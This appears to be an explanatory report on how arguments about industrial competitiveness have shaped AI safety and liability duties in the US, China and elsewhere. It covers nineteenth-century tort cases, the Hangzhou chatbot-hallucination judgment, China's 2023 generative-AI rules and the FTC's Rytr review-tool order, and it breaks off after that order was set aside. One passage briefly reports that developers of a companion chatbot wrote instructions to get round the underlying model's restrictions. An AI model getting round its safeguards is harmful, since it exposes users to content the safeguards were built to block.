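# How competitiveness arguments have changed AI safety duties in courts, agencies and legislatures in China, the US, the EU and the UK

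## Safety duties, and how a competitiveness argument can enter them

Governments that regulate artificial intelligence (AI) put safety duties on the companies that make and sell it. A safety duty is a legal obligation on those who build or supply a technology to prevent harm, test for it, report it or pay for it. Because such duties cost money and slow products down, companies, ministers and sometimes judges argue that a strict duty would harm the country's industry, or its position against other countries, and should be lighter. This is the competitiveness argument, and people have made it in China, the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom. Sometimes lawmakers or officials then softened the duty, meaning that they narrowed it, delayed it, lowered it or stopped enforcing it. Sometimes the argument failed, or the duty grew stricter anyway.

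Several companies may be involved in one AI product. The developer builds the system, the provider offers it to users, and the deployer uses it in its own business, as a hospital does when it adds a purchased chatbot to its website. One company may fill all three roles. Much of the dispute over safety duties is about which role should carry a given duty.

### Rules before harm and liability after it

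Suppose a man on a blood thinner asks a chatbot whether he can also take ibuprofen for a sore back, and it tells him he can. Taking the two drugs together raises the risk of bleeding, and he ends up in hospital with a $40,000 bill. The company that built the chatbot also offers it to the public.

The law can make that company careful either by imposing rules that apply before anyone is harmed or by making it pay for harm afterwards, which is known as liability.

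| Type of duty | What the company has to do | Who bears the $40,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Check the chatbot's medical answers before release | The patient, unless he also has a claim for compensation; a fine for skipped tests goes to the state |
| Disclosure | Publish its test results, or report the accident to an authority | The patient, with the same exception |
| Approval | Keep the chatbot off the market until a regulator permits it | The patient, with the same exception |
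| Fault-based liability | Take reasonable care | The company if it was careless, otherwise the patient |
| Strict liability | Pay for the harm its chatbot causes | The company, however careful it was |

A disclosure duty does not require a company to reach any particular level of safety, so it could publish poor test results and still comply.

Fault-based liability rests on a duty of care, the obligation to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm to others. In the patient's lawsuit, the two sides would argue about how many drug combinations the company tested and whether it warned users to ask a pharmacist. If the testing was thorough, the company has met its duty despite this error, and the patient bears the cost of his injury. Strict liability makes that dispute irrelevant, but the legal scholar Robert Rabin (2002) points out in *The Torts History Scholarship of Gary Schwartz*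 that a person suing under it still has to prove every part of the claim except the lack of care. The patient would have to show that the chatbot's answer led him to take the ibuprofen and that the ibuprofen caused the bleeding.

Whether liability works better than rules set before harm depends on the risk. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, by the economist Steven Shavell (1984), identifies four factors: who knows more about the danger, whether the company could pay for all the harm it does, whether its victims would sue, and what each system costs to run. A chatbot company probably knows its product better than any regulator does, which favours liability. But a small developer whose chatbot hurt ten thousand people could not pay them all, and a patient who never connects his bleeding with the chatbot will never sue. Both problems favour rules set before harm. Shavell's companion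 paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1984), uses a formal model to show that neither method is enough alone and that society generally does better with both.

In the nineteenth century, American steamboats were subject to both safety regulation and lawsuits. A federal law of 1838 (reproduced on GovInfo, the US government's document service) provided for skilled boiler inspectors with no interest in the manufacture of steam engines. The law proved weak, and in the eight months before Congress passed the *Steamboat Act of 1852*, seven boiler explosions killed more than seven hundred people. The new Act set precise standards for boiler construction and operating pressure and required licences. Owners whose boats passed inspection could still be sued. In *Swarthout v. New Jersey Steamboat Co* (1872), a steamboat company argued that an inspector's certificate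 was a complete defence against an injured person's claim. The New York judges disagreed because nothing in the Acts made the certificate conclusive. A chatbot company that had passed a government test would be in much the same position, unless the legislature had made passing the test a defence.

### Factories and a neighbour's buildings: Losee v. Buchanan

The idea that an industry's value to the country should count against the people it injures is much older than AI. The standard example also concerns a boiler, this one on land. According to the 1868 report of *Losee v. Buchanan*, a paper mill at Schuylerville, New York, boiled straw in a large rotary iron boiler next to Harvey Losee's buildings. The boiler exploded and landed on his property. Losee sued the Saratoga Paper Company, the manufacturers of its steam equipment, and two of the directors who ran the mill, Coe Buchanan and Daniel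 Bullard.

The judge at the first trial applied strict liability and refused to hear evidence that the defendants had been careful. An appeal court ordered a new trial, where the jury found the paper company negligent but cleared the two directors, Buchanan and Bullard. When *Losee v. Buchanan* reached New York's highest level of appeal in 1873, the main question was whether the two men were liable without fault.

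Commissioner Earl, who wrote the opinion, held that they did not. "We must have factories, machinery, dams, canals and railroads," he wrote, and a neighbour who suffers accidental damage from them gets his compensation through "the general good, in which he shares". In *Fletcher v. Rylands*, English judges had recently imposed strict liability on the owners of a reservoir that flooded a mine. Earl replied that American courts had long required proof of fault when a dam broke, a fire spread or a driver hurt someone on the road. A Pennsylvania court had required it even when an exploding mill boiler killed a customer's horse.

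The trial judge had told the jury that the defendants owed nothing if the explosion came from a casting flaw in the boiler that no known test could reveal, and Earl found no error in that instruction. The neighbor therefore bore the loss from an undetectable defect. Under fault-based liability, a patient likewise bears the loss from a chatbot error that no reasonable test would catch.

Earl still approved an earlier New York decision that made a canal company pay for damage from rocks it had blasted onto a neighbour's house. The company was liable without proof of carelessness because the damage was the direct and necessary result of the blasting. As Earl read the precedents, he left the existing duty in place and declined to create a stricter one.

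### Did American courts subsidise industry?

The legal historian Morton Horwitz (1977), in *The Transformation of American Law, 1780-1860*, argued that passages like Earl's belonged to a much larger and earlier movement, in which judges after 1790 slowly reshaped the law to favour economic growth. Tort law, the law of compensation for injuries, was part of this. John Fabian Witt and Karen Tani explain how it changed in Open Casebook's *Notes* on the Massachusetts case *Brown v. Kendall*. Courts had once come close to holding people liable for accidents however careful they had been. Once judges required proof of negligence, a new factory or railway no longer paid for accidents that happened without its fault, and the victims paid instead. Horwitz wrote that this threw the burden of development on "the weakest and least active elements in the population". Jenny Wahl (2002) quotes that sentence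 in *Twice-Told Tales*, an economist's critique of the book, and then sets out what Horwitz would have to prove.

According to Wahl, Horwitz must describe the older law correctly, say what the law would have looked like without the change, show that the two differed in the direction he claims, and show that judges conspired to bring the change about. She thinks he fails on all four, and that economic efficiency explains the cases better than a transfer from poor to rich. The first three requirements are fair, but the last seems too demanding, since judges with similar backgrounds could favour industry without any agreement among themselves.

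For a 1981 article, Gary Schwartz, a law professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, read every nineteenth-century tort opinion of the supreme courts of New Hampshire and California. For a second article, in 1989, he read the opinions of South Carolina, Maryland and Delaware up to 1860. According to Rabin's summary, Schwartz found little evidence that strict liability had ever been the general rule, so judges had no strict standard to abandon. Once industry arrived, the courts applied negligence vigorously and were reluctant to reject a claim just because the victim had also been careless. They held railways and other passenger carriers to something close to strict liability. Schwartz concluded that judges meant industry to pay for the harm it caused.

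Schwartz admitted that injured workers were a large exception. They usually lost, because the courts held that they had accepted the risks of the job or that a fellow worker, rather than the employer, was to blame. He guessed that judges pitied sailors and identified with railway passengers but felt little for railway workers. Rabin calls this explanation strained. He thinks judges saw a workplace injury as a matter of contract, with the danger included in the bargain.

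Two criticisms limit Schwartz's reply. Rabin accepts his reading of the opinions but notes that many injuries never produced an opinion, because the law recognised no duty. Someone hurt by a badly made ladder, for example, generally had no claim against the manufacturer unless he had bought it directly from them. Thomas Russell (1991), in *Historical Study of Personal Injury Litigation*, objects to using appeal decisions at all. Trial records show that few people sued in tort. In Chippewa County, Wisconsin, tort cases made up only 5 of 291 civil suits between 1854 and 1864. Russell also finds it odd to study industry through slave states. Of the eighteen South Carolina personal injury decisions before 1860, fourteen concerned slaves, and Schwartz set those aside for separate treatment.

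Horwitz's account of a retreat from strict liability looks doubtful on this evidence. Schwartz's account of courts that made industry pay holds for the people who could sue, a minority of the injured. The dispute also shows that industry may receive a hidden subsidy when a legal standard sounds demanding but other rules keep most victims out of court.

### Four versions of the argument

Earl's factories and Horwitz's subsidy both concern economic growth. Other speakers who say that a duty will hurt industry mean something else, and each version of the argument needs different facts to support it.

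The growth version of the argument is that lighter duties let companies build more, and everybody gains. It would apply even to a country with no competitors. The gain has to exceed the harm to justify leaving the patient to bear the $40,000. Earl's reasoning also requires that the injured share in the gain enough to make up for their loss, and he offered no evidence that Losee did.

The strength of a competitiveness argument about a rival country depends on what the rival does and how the safety duty works. If the duty covers every chatbot offered to a country's patients, foreign providers have to meet it too, so it doesn't put domestic companies at a disadvantage to them at home. Domestic companies may still be at a disadvantage in export markets. They may also be at a disadvantage if the duty applies to building the system rather than selling it, because foreign developers then don't have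 to meet it. The argument is also weaker if the rival imposes a similar duty.

When a duty falls on an industry that is still small, a single large judgment might put a start-up out of business before it can make a safe product, and the answer may be to protect the industry until it matures. Witt and Tani give the modern example of Colorado and several other states, which have passed laws shielding private spaceflight companies from liability. Because this argument rests on the industry's youth, the protection should have an end date. Not all liability shields depend on youth. Congress has also shielded gun manufacturers from suits by victims of criminal shootings, and vaccine makers from ordinary suits over bad reactions to childhood vaccines.

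Simplification is the hardest version of the competitiveness argument to judge from the outside. If a company has to report the same chatbot accident to two agencies on two different forms, merging the forms saves money without harming patients. If the merged form leaves out the question about injuries, the change softens the duty, even if it is called simplification. Telling the two apart requires comparing the old text with the new one. Speakers often use several versions of the argument in one speech.

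### Three questions to put to each case

A competitiveness argument may appear in a decision's operative legal reasons, in a statement that accompanies the decision, or only in lobbying. Operative reasons are those on which the legal result rests, such as the grounds of a judgment or the findings in an agency's order. A press release or a minister's speech shows what the decision-maker wanted the public to hear. A company's letter to a legislator shows what the company wanted, but whether it influenced the result needs separate proof. *Losee* is an unusually clear case because Earl's passage about factories is part of the operative reasons. An argument's absence from the reasons proves less than its presence, because officials may have legal or political motives for leaving it out.

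A competitiveness argument can change the content of a duty, its timing, how someone proves a breach, or how the authorities enforce it. A legislature could keep every word of a duty to test medical chatbots and still soften it by delaying its start by two years or by dismissing the inspectors. Changes to the rules of proof can also affect how strict a duty is in practice. Under the 1838 US steamboat law, an escape of steam that injured someone counted as evidence of negligence, which the owners had to disprove (*Steamboat New World v. King*, Supreme Court report on GovInfo). Similarly, in *Rose v. Stephens & Condit Transp. Co* (1882), a federal court in New York held that a jury may infer negligence from a boiler explosion. In both cases the owner still owed only a duty of care, but the injured person found it much easier to win. Returning the burden of proof to the injured person would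 soften the duty, just as lowering the standard of care would.

The last question is whether the result would have been the same without the argument. The answer can only be a probability. The same result is more likely if the decision-maker had an independent legal ground for it, or if the same thing happened where nobody raised the argument. Earlier trends matter as well. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, a statistical study of steamboat explosions, deaths and traffic, found that the 1852 Act cut explosions sharply at first, but boilers had been getting safer per passenger-mile from the beginning. Comparing only the years just before and after the Act would therefore overstate its effect, and the same kind of comparison could overstate the effect of a lobbying campaign on a duty that was later softened.

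Earl would probably have reached the same result in *Losee* without his view of factories. A long line of American decisions required fault, and he called the English rule "in direct conflict with the law as settled in this country". But the blasting case was a New York precedent for strict liability that he could have extended to boilers, and his view of factories may have made him less willing to do so.

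## China: the Hangzhou chatbot judgment and the rules behind it

In December 2025 the Hangzhou Internet Court, which specialises in online disputes, decided China's first lawsuit over a chatbot "hallucination", false information that an AI system presents as fact. The judges required proof of fault, as Commissioner Earl did in *Losee*, and like him they gave the needs of industry as one of their reasons. The fullest account is Zhejiang Fazhi Bao's *全国首例生成式AI“幻觉”引发侵权之诉* (2026), a newspaper report with comments by a judge of the court and a law professor. The court released its own summary on 29 December 2025. CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (2026), a case note by lawyers at King & Wood Mallesons, reports that the judgment itself was still not public in February 2026, so outsiders know the reasoning only from summaries.

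### A wrong campus and a promise of 100,000 yuan

A man named only as Liang signed up for a general-purpose chatbot in March 2025. On 29 June he asked it about applying to a university, and it gave him false information about one of the university's campuses. Liang corrected and scolded it, but it kept generating replies that the campus existed, then generated a settlement proposal under which he would receive 100,000 yuan (about $14,700) if its information proved wrong. After Liang pasted in admissions details from the university's website, it generated a reply that admitted the error and suggested he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued there for 9,999 yuan.

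One company both developed the chatbot and provided it to the public. It argued that text from a model is not a promise by the company, that it had taken reasonable care, and that Liang had lost nothing.

The judges rejected the claim based on the promise. Under Chinese law, only people, companies and other organisations can make legally binding statements, so the chatbot could not make a promise itself or act as the company's agent or messenger. The company had not used the model to set or pass on an offer, and it had never indicated that it would honour what the model generated. Liang also could not reasonably rely on a randomly generated promise, given how people generally regard such text. This reasoning seems to allow a different result if, for example, a shop sets up a chatbot to offer refunds on its behalf.

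### Why the court required fault

That left Liang with a claim in tort, where the choice between strict liability and fault could matter, since the information was plainly wrong. The court applied the general fault rule in Article 1165 of China's Civil Code. It refused to treat the chatbot as a product, whose producer would be strictly liable for defects. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026), a guide by practising lawyers, and the newspaper report give the same four reasons:

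1. A chatbot has no specific, fixed purpose, and no workable quality standard exists for inspecting it.
2. The information it generates does not normally carry the high degree of danger for which the Civil Code has a separate strict rule.
3. The provider cannot sufficiently foresee or control what the chatbot generates.
4. Strict liability could unduly burden providers and restrict the development of the AI industry.

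The last of these is the growth version of the competitiveness argument, with no mention of a rival country. It is one of the court's operative reasons, so the judgment is as clear a record as *Losee* of a court relying on such an argument.

The judges could probably have reached the fault rule without the competitiveness argument. Under the Civil Code, liability ordinarily depends on fault, and strict liability applies only where a statute provides for it, as Chinese statutes do for defective products. If a chatbot counts as a service, the ordinary rule applies. To classify it that way, the court could draw on a 2023 regulation, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, whose Article 2 covers chatbots of this kind.

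The reasons about quality, danger and control support this classification less well than their number suggests. The supposed lack of a quality standard is hard to reconcile with the court's demand that a chatbot's reliability reach the market average, because someone has to measure that average. Low danger rules out the Code's special rule for highly dangerous activities, but it has little to do with product liability. Makers of kettles are strictly liable for defective ones, even though kettles are not highly dangerous. The argument about weak foresight and control concerns fairness to the provider, so it is close to the policy reason.

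So the classification was open to dispute. Cheng Xiao, the Tsinghua University law professor who commented on the case in the newspaper, says scholars disagree sharply about the right liability rule for generative AI. When the law leaves a judge a choice, the judge's view of what an industry needs can decide it, and nobody outside the court can tell whether that happened here.

The comment by Judge Xiao Wan, who heads the court's cross-border trade division, suggests a smaller role for policy. Xiao first wrote that product liability has no basis in statute or legal theory for these disputes, because a traditional product has a definite form, function and range of risks, whereas a chatbot produces a unique response to each open-ended instruction. Xiao then warned that heavy strict liability at an early stage of the technology could have a "chilling effect" and slow or even block innovation.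 This warning relies on the industry being young, but the fault rule has no end date. Xiao's answer is that courts will keep working out the standard of care case by case, so providers of a mature technology would presumably face a stricter one.

Cheng treats industrial policy similarly. He lists the state's policy of promoting AI as one of several factors behind the fault rule, along with the statutes and the low danger of generated text. He doesn't treat it as decisive, but he doesn't object to judges relying on it.

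The choice of rule made no difference to Liang, because strict liability would also have required him to prove loss and causation. He said the false information had made him miss a chance to apply and spend money on checking facts and asserting his rights, but he offered no valid evidence of these losses. The judges also found that the chatbot's error had not materially influenced his decisions about applying. The policy reason matters for later claimants who have a loss to prove.

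### What the provider still had to do

The company won because it had met its duty of care, which the court explained in some detail. A provider must strictly review toxic, harmful or illegal content. Cheng reads this as a duty to achieve a result: if the chatbot generates something the law forbids, the provider is at fault. In practice this is close to strict liability, and on this point the judges were evidently not worried about a chilling effect.

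The provider's duty is lighter for ordinary false information. It must prominently warn users that AI generated the text and that it may be wrong. When a question touches on someone's physical safety or property, it must give an explicit caution at the right time and place. The court found the company's notices on its welcome page, in its user agreement and in the chat interface sufficient.

The provider must also take the technical measures common in the industry, so that the chatbot's reliability reaches the market average. The company used retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system looks up documents and draws on them for its answer. The court also gave the company credit for completing the required security assessment and filing, and for having several layers of safeguards. CTILS explains that the judges did not think any provider of a general chatbot could check every answer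 before the user sees it. Article 4(5) of the Interim Measures requires only effective measures to improve accuracy, and a provider can meet that requirement even if its chatbot gives wrong information about a campus.

Providers owe a higher duty when their services extend into fields that involve life safety or mental health, such as healthcare, psychological counselling or emotional companionship. They must meet stricter technical requirements and take special protective measures.

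The patient on a blood thinner would do better under these duties than Liang did. He was physically injured, whereas the court classed Liang's alleged loss as purely economic and so refused to infer wrongdoing from the loss alone. The patient's question about ibuprofen concerned his safety, so the provider owed him an explicit warning, and a general notice on the welcome page might not have been enough. It is less clear whether the stricter technical requirements would apply, because a general chatbot that answers a medical question is not obviously a healthcare service, although it does the same job for the patient.

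A weakness of tying the accuracy duty to industry practice is that if all providers neglect the same precaution, each still meets the average. The court called the duty dynamic because the average may rise as the technology improves, but it left the industry to determine how fast it rises.

The patient would also have to prove fault, but the company holds the records of what it tested. In *Fault-Based Liability for Artificial Intelligence Torts*, the legal scholar Hong Wu (2026) proposes keeping the fault rule but adding rules on transparency and the disclosure of evidence to ease the burden on victims. Wu also makes the growth argument, proposing to exempt non-commercial, fully open-source AI from liability to encourage its growth, but concedes that open release may increase misuse.

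The lawyers at King & Wood Mallesons think it is still unclear what a Chinese court would require in harder cases, such as when a hallucination leads to the death or mental injury of a child or another vulnerable user.

### The 2023 rules, before and after

Much of the court's leniency towards false answers came from the Interim Measures, and an earlier draft of them would have given Liang a better argument. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, published that draft in April 2023 and issued the final text jointly with six other agencies in July 2023. In *中国生成AI規制における「規制と技術革新」の均衡点*, the Kobe University scholar Kawashima (2025) describes the draft as heavily oriented towards control and sees an abrupt turn towards technological innovation in the final text, a reading that the two texts support.

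| Subject | April 2023 draft | July 2023 final text |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Developing or using generative AI products to serve the public (Article 2) | Services to the public; research and internal use are expressly exempt (Article 2) |
| Accuracy | Generated content must be true and accurate (Article 4) | Providers must take effective measures to improve accuracy and reliability (Article 4) |
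| Training data | Providers must be able to guarantee that the data are true, accurate, objective and diverse (Article 7) | Providers must take effective measures to improve the data in these respects (Article 7) |
| Security assessment | Before any service to the public (Article 6) | Only for services able to influence public opinion or mobilise people (Article 17) |
| Over-reliance | Providers must guard against it in all users (Article 10) | Providers must guard against it in minors (Article 10) |
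| Faulty output | Within three months, providers must stop the model generating it again (Article 15) | Providers must act promptly on illegal content and report it, with no fixed period for correcting the model (Article 14) |
| Fines | Up to 100,000 yuan under the measures themselves (Article 20) | No separate fine; penalties come from other laws (Article 21) |

Under the draft, the chatbot's false claim about the campus would have breached the accuracy rule, and the company would have had three months to stop the model repeating it. The judges would still have had to decide what the breach meant for a private claim, but they could hardly have written that the rules require only an effort to be accurate. The draft also used the phrase "generative AI products" throughout, although its title referred to services. A judge inclined to treat chatbots as products could have drawn some support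 from that phrase, which the final text dropped.

The final measures state the competitiveness argument as a general principle in Article 3, which gives development and security equal weight and requires regulators to be "inclusive and prudent". The article gives no reasons for particular changes to the draft, so the argument's effect on each duty has to be inferred. The accuracy rule would probably have been softened in any country that wanted chatbots, because no developer could guarantee true output in 2023, or can now. But companies could have carried out a security assessment for every public service, as the draft required, or protected adults as well as minors from over-reliance. Concern for the industry better explains why the regulator narrowed those duties, though it may also have wanted to save its staff for the services it worried about most.

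If this is right, the competitiveness argument influenced the Hangzhou result more in 2023 than in 2025. By the time Liang sued, the regulators had removed the duty that would have helped his case most. The court gave a policy reason for its choice, but the final measures had already made that choice easy.

### The Supreme People's Court and the "margin for error"

A judgment of the Hangzhou Internet Court does not bind other Chinese courts, but the country's highest court soon gave it wide publicity. On 9 March 2026 its president, Zhang Jun, presented the annual report to the National People's Congress, the national legislature. He told delegates that judges had accurately grasped the space for error in technological innovation (Supreme People's Court, 2026). *China's top court says it treats AI cases with care* (Dang, 2026) translates the phrase as "margin for error". His example was an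 unnamed generative AI service that had made a mistake. The court in that case found no infringement because the developer had taken due care and the plaintiff had suffered no actual harm. These are the facts of Liang's case, or of one very like it.

The passage appears under the heading of serving the country's self-reliance in science and technology. The Hangzhou judges had written only about the growth of an industry. Self-reliance is about China's position against other countries, so the court's leaders had moved the case closer to the rivalry version of the argument. They did so in a political report after the judgment, so the report can't have influenced that judgment, but it may well influence the next one. The report also promised firm action against people who use AI to infringe others' rights or disrupt social order.

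In April 2026, officials announced that the Supreme People's Court was drafting a judicial guideline on AI disputes (Cao, 2026, *China’s supreme court drafts guidelines to tackle AI disputes*). They spoke mainly about intellectual property, data, and balancing the protection of data rights against development and use. A guideline focused on those subjects might include little about people injured by chatbots.

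### Where Chinese duties grew stricter

The Hangzhou court had ruled against another AI provider fifteen months before it ruled for the chatbot company in Liang's case. The earlier case concerned Ultraman, the hero of a Japanese science fiction series. Users of an image-generation platform had uploaded LoRA models, which are small add-ons that steer an image generator towards a particular subject. The Ultraman add-on let anyone produce recognisable pictures of the character, and the copyright holder sued for 300,000 yuan.

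The platform argued that it only hosted its users' uploads and was therefore protected by the "safe harbour" for such services. The court rejected this defence. According to Hogan Lovells, the platform had recommended the Ultraman models on its homepage, earned money from memberships, and stated in its terms that it would not review uploads. It had introduced some controls after the copyright owner sued, which showed that it could have done so earlier. In September 2024 the court found that the platform had contributed to its users' infringement and ordered it to pay 30,000 yuan and delete the infringing material. An appeal court upheld the ruling that December.

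Predictability was central to the reasoning. AI images are normally random, the judges said, but the add-on reproduced Ultraman reliably, so the platform should have foreseen the infringement. The Hangzhou court later excused Liang's provider because the provider could not foresee or control particular answers. The two rulings are consistent, since under both a provider with more control over its output has a greater duty. The third reason in Liang's case will therefore probably weaken as providers get better at controlling their models.

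The growth argument appeared in the Ultraman appeal too. According to the law firm CMS, the appeal judges favoured a lenient standard for input data and training, to foster generative AI, and a stricter one for outputs and their use. The argument therefore softened the duty for data and training, but the platform still lost because of what happened at the output and use stage.

Other Chinese courts have ruled both for and against AI providers. *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026* (Ma, Xu and Wu, 2026) reports that the Guangzhou Internet Court had already held a different platform liable for Ultraman images in February 2024. *The world's first case involving a generative artificial intelligence* (Jiang and Wu) describes that ruling as the first anywhere on a provider's copyright liability for generated content. The court told the platform to set up a complaints channel, warn users about infringement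 and label AI content prominently. Chambers' *Intellectual Property 2026* (2026) reports that in November 2025 a Shanghai court cleared a platform that had a complaints mechanism and copyright clauses in its user agreement, and held the user liable instead. *AI firms penalized for fake product review scheme*, by the journalist Jiang (2026), reports that a Hangzhou appeal court ordered two generative AI providers to pay a social media platform 100,000 yuan for mass-producing fake product endorsements. The claimants who won against AI providers in these cases were businesses. That may be chance in so small a group, but a company protecting a registered character or a platform is better placed to sue than a school-leaver who was given a wrong address.

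In September 2025 a district court in Shanghai convicted two developers of Alien Chat, a companion chatbot, of producing obscene material for profit, and sent them to prison. They appealed, and a higher court heard the case in January 2026. The first court found that they had written instructions to get round the underlying model's restrictions, so their conduct was deliberate, unlike that of a careful developer whose model produces illegal content at random. Even so, the conviction is consistent with the strict treatment of illegal content in Liang's case, and the industry's need for room to make mistakes did not protect the developers.

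Companion chatbots also have their own regulation, the Interim Measures for the Administration of Anthropomorphic Interactive Services, which took effect on 15 July 2026. According to a summary in *人工智能月刊* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Merits & Tree, providers may not deliberately blur the line between human and machine, or design a service to replace real social contact, control users psychologically or foster dependence. They may not exploit a user's illness or age to induce unreasonable spending, and minors and older people get special protection. The Measures restore, for this one kind of chatbot, the protection of adults against over-reliance that regulators dropped in July 2023.

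The firm adds that providers cannot dilute their responsibility by pointing to the machine's autonomous behaviour. The firm used AI to prepare part of the newsletter, so its paraphrase calls for some caution. If it is accurate, the rule is in tension with the Hangzhou court's third reason. A provider of AI companions who told a court that nobody could have foreseen a particular reply would be making the kind of excuse the measures are meant to exclude. The Hangzhou court had itself placed emotional companionship under the higher duty.

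The National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, was one of the five bodies that issued the companion measures, and it also co-issued the softened rules of 2023. The involvement of an agency responsible for growth therefore does not by itself predict softer duties.

Enforcement has not obviously slackened either. The same newsletter reports the first phase of a campaign that the internet regulator began in April 2026 against AI services that had not registered their models, had weak content filters or failed to label AI content. By early July officials had acted against more than 14,000 websites, apps, agents and other AI products and removed over six million items of illegal information. These figures come from the regulator and measure activity, which may be a poor guide to how much safer users are. But they count against the idea that China keeps strict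 rules on paper without enforcing them.

### A national AI law, dropped and revived

China still regulates AI through ministerial measures, court rulings and general statutes. The State Council, China's cabinet, included a draft AI law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 but not in its plan for 2025. Delegates to the legislature proposed such a law that year. *Updates on NPC Delegates' 2025 Legislative Proposals*, by the lawyer Changhao in the NPC Observer newsletter, includes it among the recurring proposals on which official reports gave no meaningful news. The State Council's plans list projects without giving reasons, so the omission does not show that officials feared a law would hurt the industry.

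The scholars themselves offer another explanation. *我国提出加快人工智能健康发展立法 专家建议* (Li, 2026) carries a Legal Daily interview with Zhi Zhenfeng of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences. Zhi says that China has chosen to legislate sector by sector, solve specific problems quickly and write a single law when conditions are ripe. He thinks AI uses differ so much between industries that an early general law would contain little beyond principles. He also wants the eventual law to give innovation a prominent place, with tolerance for mistakes and regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out products under supervision. Both considerations would favour delay, and the public record does not show how much each mattered.

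The law returned to the agenda in stages in 2026. In March the legislature's leaders promised only more research on AI legislation, according to China Daily, while the justice minister said work on it would speed up that year. On 11 May the State Council published a plan that called for faster progress on "comprehensive legislation for the healthy development of artificial intelligence", as translated in China IP Law Update's *China State Council's 2026 Legislative Work Plan*. The legislature's own plan, published the same day, still listed the law only as a preparatory project, which the responsible bodies should research and draft, with deliberation to follow if circumstances allowed.

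The strongest statements since then have come from the planning agency. On 31 July its spokesman, Jiang Yi, promised to speed up the AI law, according to the Hong Kong Economic Journal's *AI法丨發改委:加快立法進程 應對AI衝擊經濟和就業*. At the same briefing he pointed to growth of more than 30 per cent in AI-related industries. At a press conference on 3 November another official, Wang Ruomeng, said the agency would accelerate a "foundational, comprehensive" law and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) noted that China still had no unified national AI law. At the November press conference officials also presented plans for more AI in factories, energy and healthcare, according to China Daily's *Use of AI to expand across industries* (2026).

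A law with growth among its aims need not be lenient. Merits & Tree expects clear rules on data use and responsibility to give compliant companies a competitive advantage, contrary to the usual argument that regulation makes companies less competitive. Zhi wants to give the existing duties on algorithm filing, transparency and safety assessment more authority by moving them from ministerial rules into higher-ranking law. Dai Xin, a law professor at Peking University interviewed with him, would allow companies some room for trial and error once they meet a minimum safety standard, but also wants social protections because the industry depends on public trust.

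Zhi also asks the legislature to divide responsibility clearly between developers, providers and users, and to improve remedies for people whom AI has harmed. Such provisions could confirm the Hangzhou court's fault rule, replace it, or keep it but shift the burden of proof, so that a provider with all the testing records would have to show that it had been careful.

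## The US Federal Trade Commission's reversal of the Rytr order

In the same month as the Hangzhou judgment, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) also cited the needs of the AI industry when it removed a safety duty. The FTC enforces Section 5 of the FTC Act, which forbids unfair or deceptive business practices. In 2024 it ordered Rytr, a company that sells AI writing tools, not to offer a tool for writing customer reviews. On 22 December 2025, under new leadership, it cancelled that order.

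### What the 2024 order forbade

A consent order is a settlement. FTC staff investigate a company and draft a complaint, and the company accepts terms instead of fighting the case. According to the notice on Rytr in the Federal Register (2024), the FTC then takes public comments for 30 days and decides whether to make the agreement final. In the FTC's *Decision and Order* of 16 December 2024, Rytr neither admitted nor denied the allegations, and no judge ruled on them. A consent order binds only the company that signs it, but other companies study it for signs of what the agency will pursue next.

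Rytr sold subscriptions to 43 writing tools, for jobs such as emails, blog posts and story plots. One, "Testimonial & Review", produced a review from a few words and a choice of tone. The FTC's *Complaint* describes a user who typed "this product" and "dog shampoo" and received a review from a happy owner saying their dog now shed less and had a shinier coat, details the user had not supplied. Twenty-four subscribers generated more than 10,000 reviews each. One generated over 83,000 for packing and moving services, and another over 39,200 in one month for "replica" designer handbags and watches.

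The order banned Rytr for 20 years from selling any service dedicated to generating customer reviews or promoted for that purpose. Rytr also had to file a compliance report and keep records. It could still sell its other tools, and it had already withdrawn the review tool before the FTC announced the case in September 2024. The order therefore had little effect on Rytr beyond requiring paperwork and preventing it from bringing the tool back.

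### The two legal theories

The FTC's first charge was that Rytr had supplied the "means and instrumentalities" of deception. This theory dates to a 1922 Supreme Court case, *FTC v. Winsted Hosiery*, about a clothing company that falsely labelled its goods as wool. The retailers who bought the clothes knew the truth, but the Court still held the company responsible because it had given them the means to defraud shoppers. In the FTC's view, Rytr had done much the same by giving its subscribers false reviews to post.

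The other charge was unfairness. Under the FTC Act, a practice is unfair only if it causes or is likely to cause substantial harm that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh. The FTC alleged that shoppers waste money because of fake reviews and cannot tell them from real ones. It saw no benefits to weigh against this harm because, it said, the tool had "no or de minimis reasonable, legitimate use", meaning none or almost none.

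The consumer organisation Consumer Reports (2024) supported the case and called the injury substantial and foreseeable. According to MediaPost's *FTC Finalizes Settlement With AI Company Rytr*, it noted that the tool had few fields for facts about a product but several settings for tone and creativity. This design is probably the best evidence for the majority, because a tool for honest reviewers would need details of their experience.

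Industry groups objected to the order, and the Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA) warned in its *Letter to FTC on Rytr Order* (2024) of a chilling effect on the whole AI industry. The FTC (2024) replied to SIIA, the trade group TechNet and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz that the case was "narrowly focused" on its facts, and that a company would not break the law simply by offering to generate reviews. It also rejected consumer groups' requests for stricter terms, such as requiring Rytr to block prompts clearly written to produce reviews in bulk.

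The commissioners approved the order by three votes to two. The two Republicans gave their reasons for dissenting in the *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024) and the *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak* (2024). Ferguson argued that the majority's theory would also hold the makers of pencils and word processors liable, since people can write lies with those too. Holyoak stressed that the FTC had not identified any posted review generated by Rytr. She also thought that a draft with invented details can help an honest reviewer. For example, a dog owner who reads that a shampoo reduced shedding may remember that her dog shed more, and say so in her review.

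### The order of December 2025

By late 2025 Ferguson was chairman and only two of the five seats were filled, both by Republicans. They voted 2-0 to set the Rytr order aside. The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* begins with Executive Order 14179, which President Trump signed in January 2025 so that the United States could "win the race to achieve global dominance" in AI. That executive order called for an AI Action Plan, which the White House published in July 2025. Under the Plan, the FTC was to review its past orders and, where appropriate, change or cancel "any that unduly burden AI innovation".

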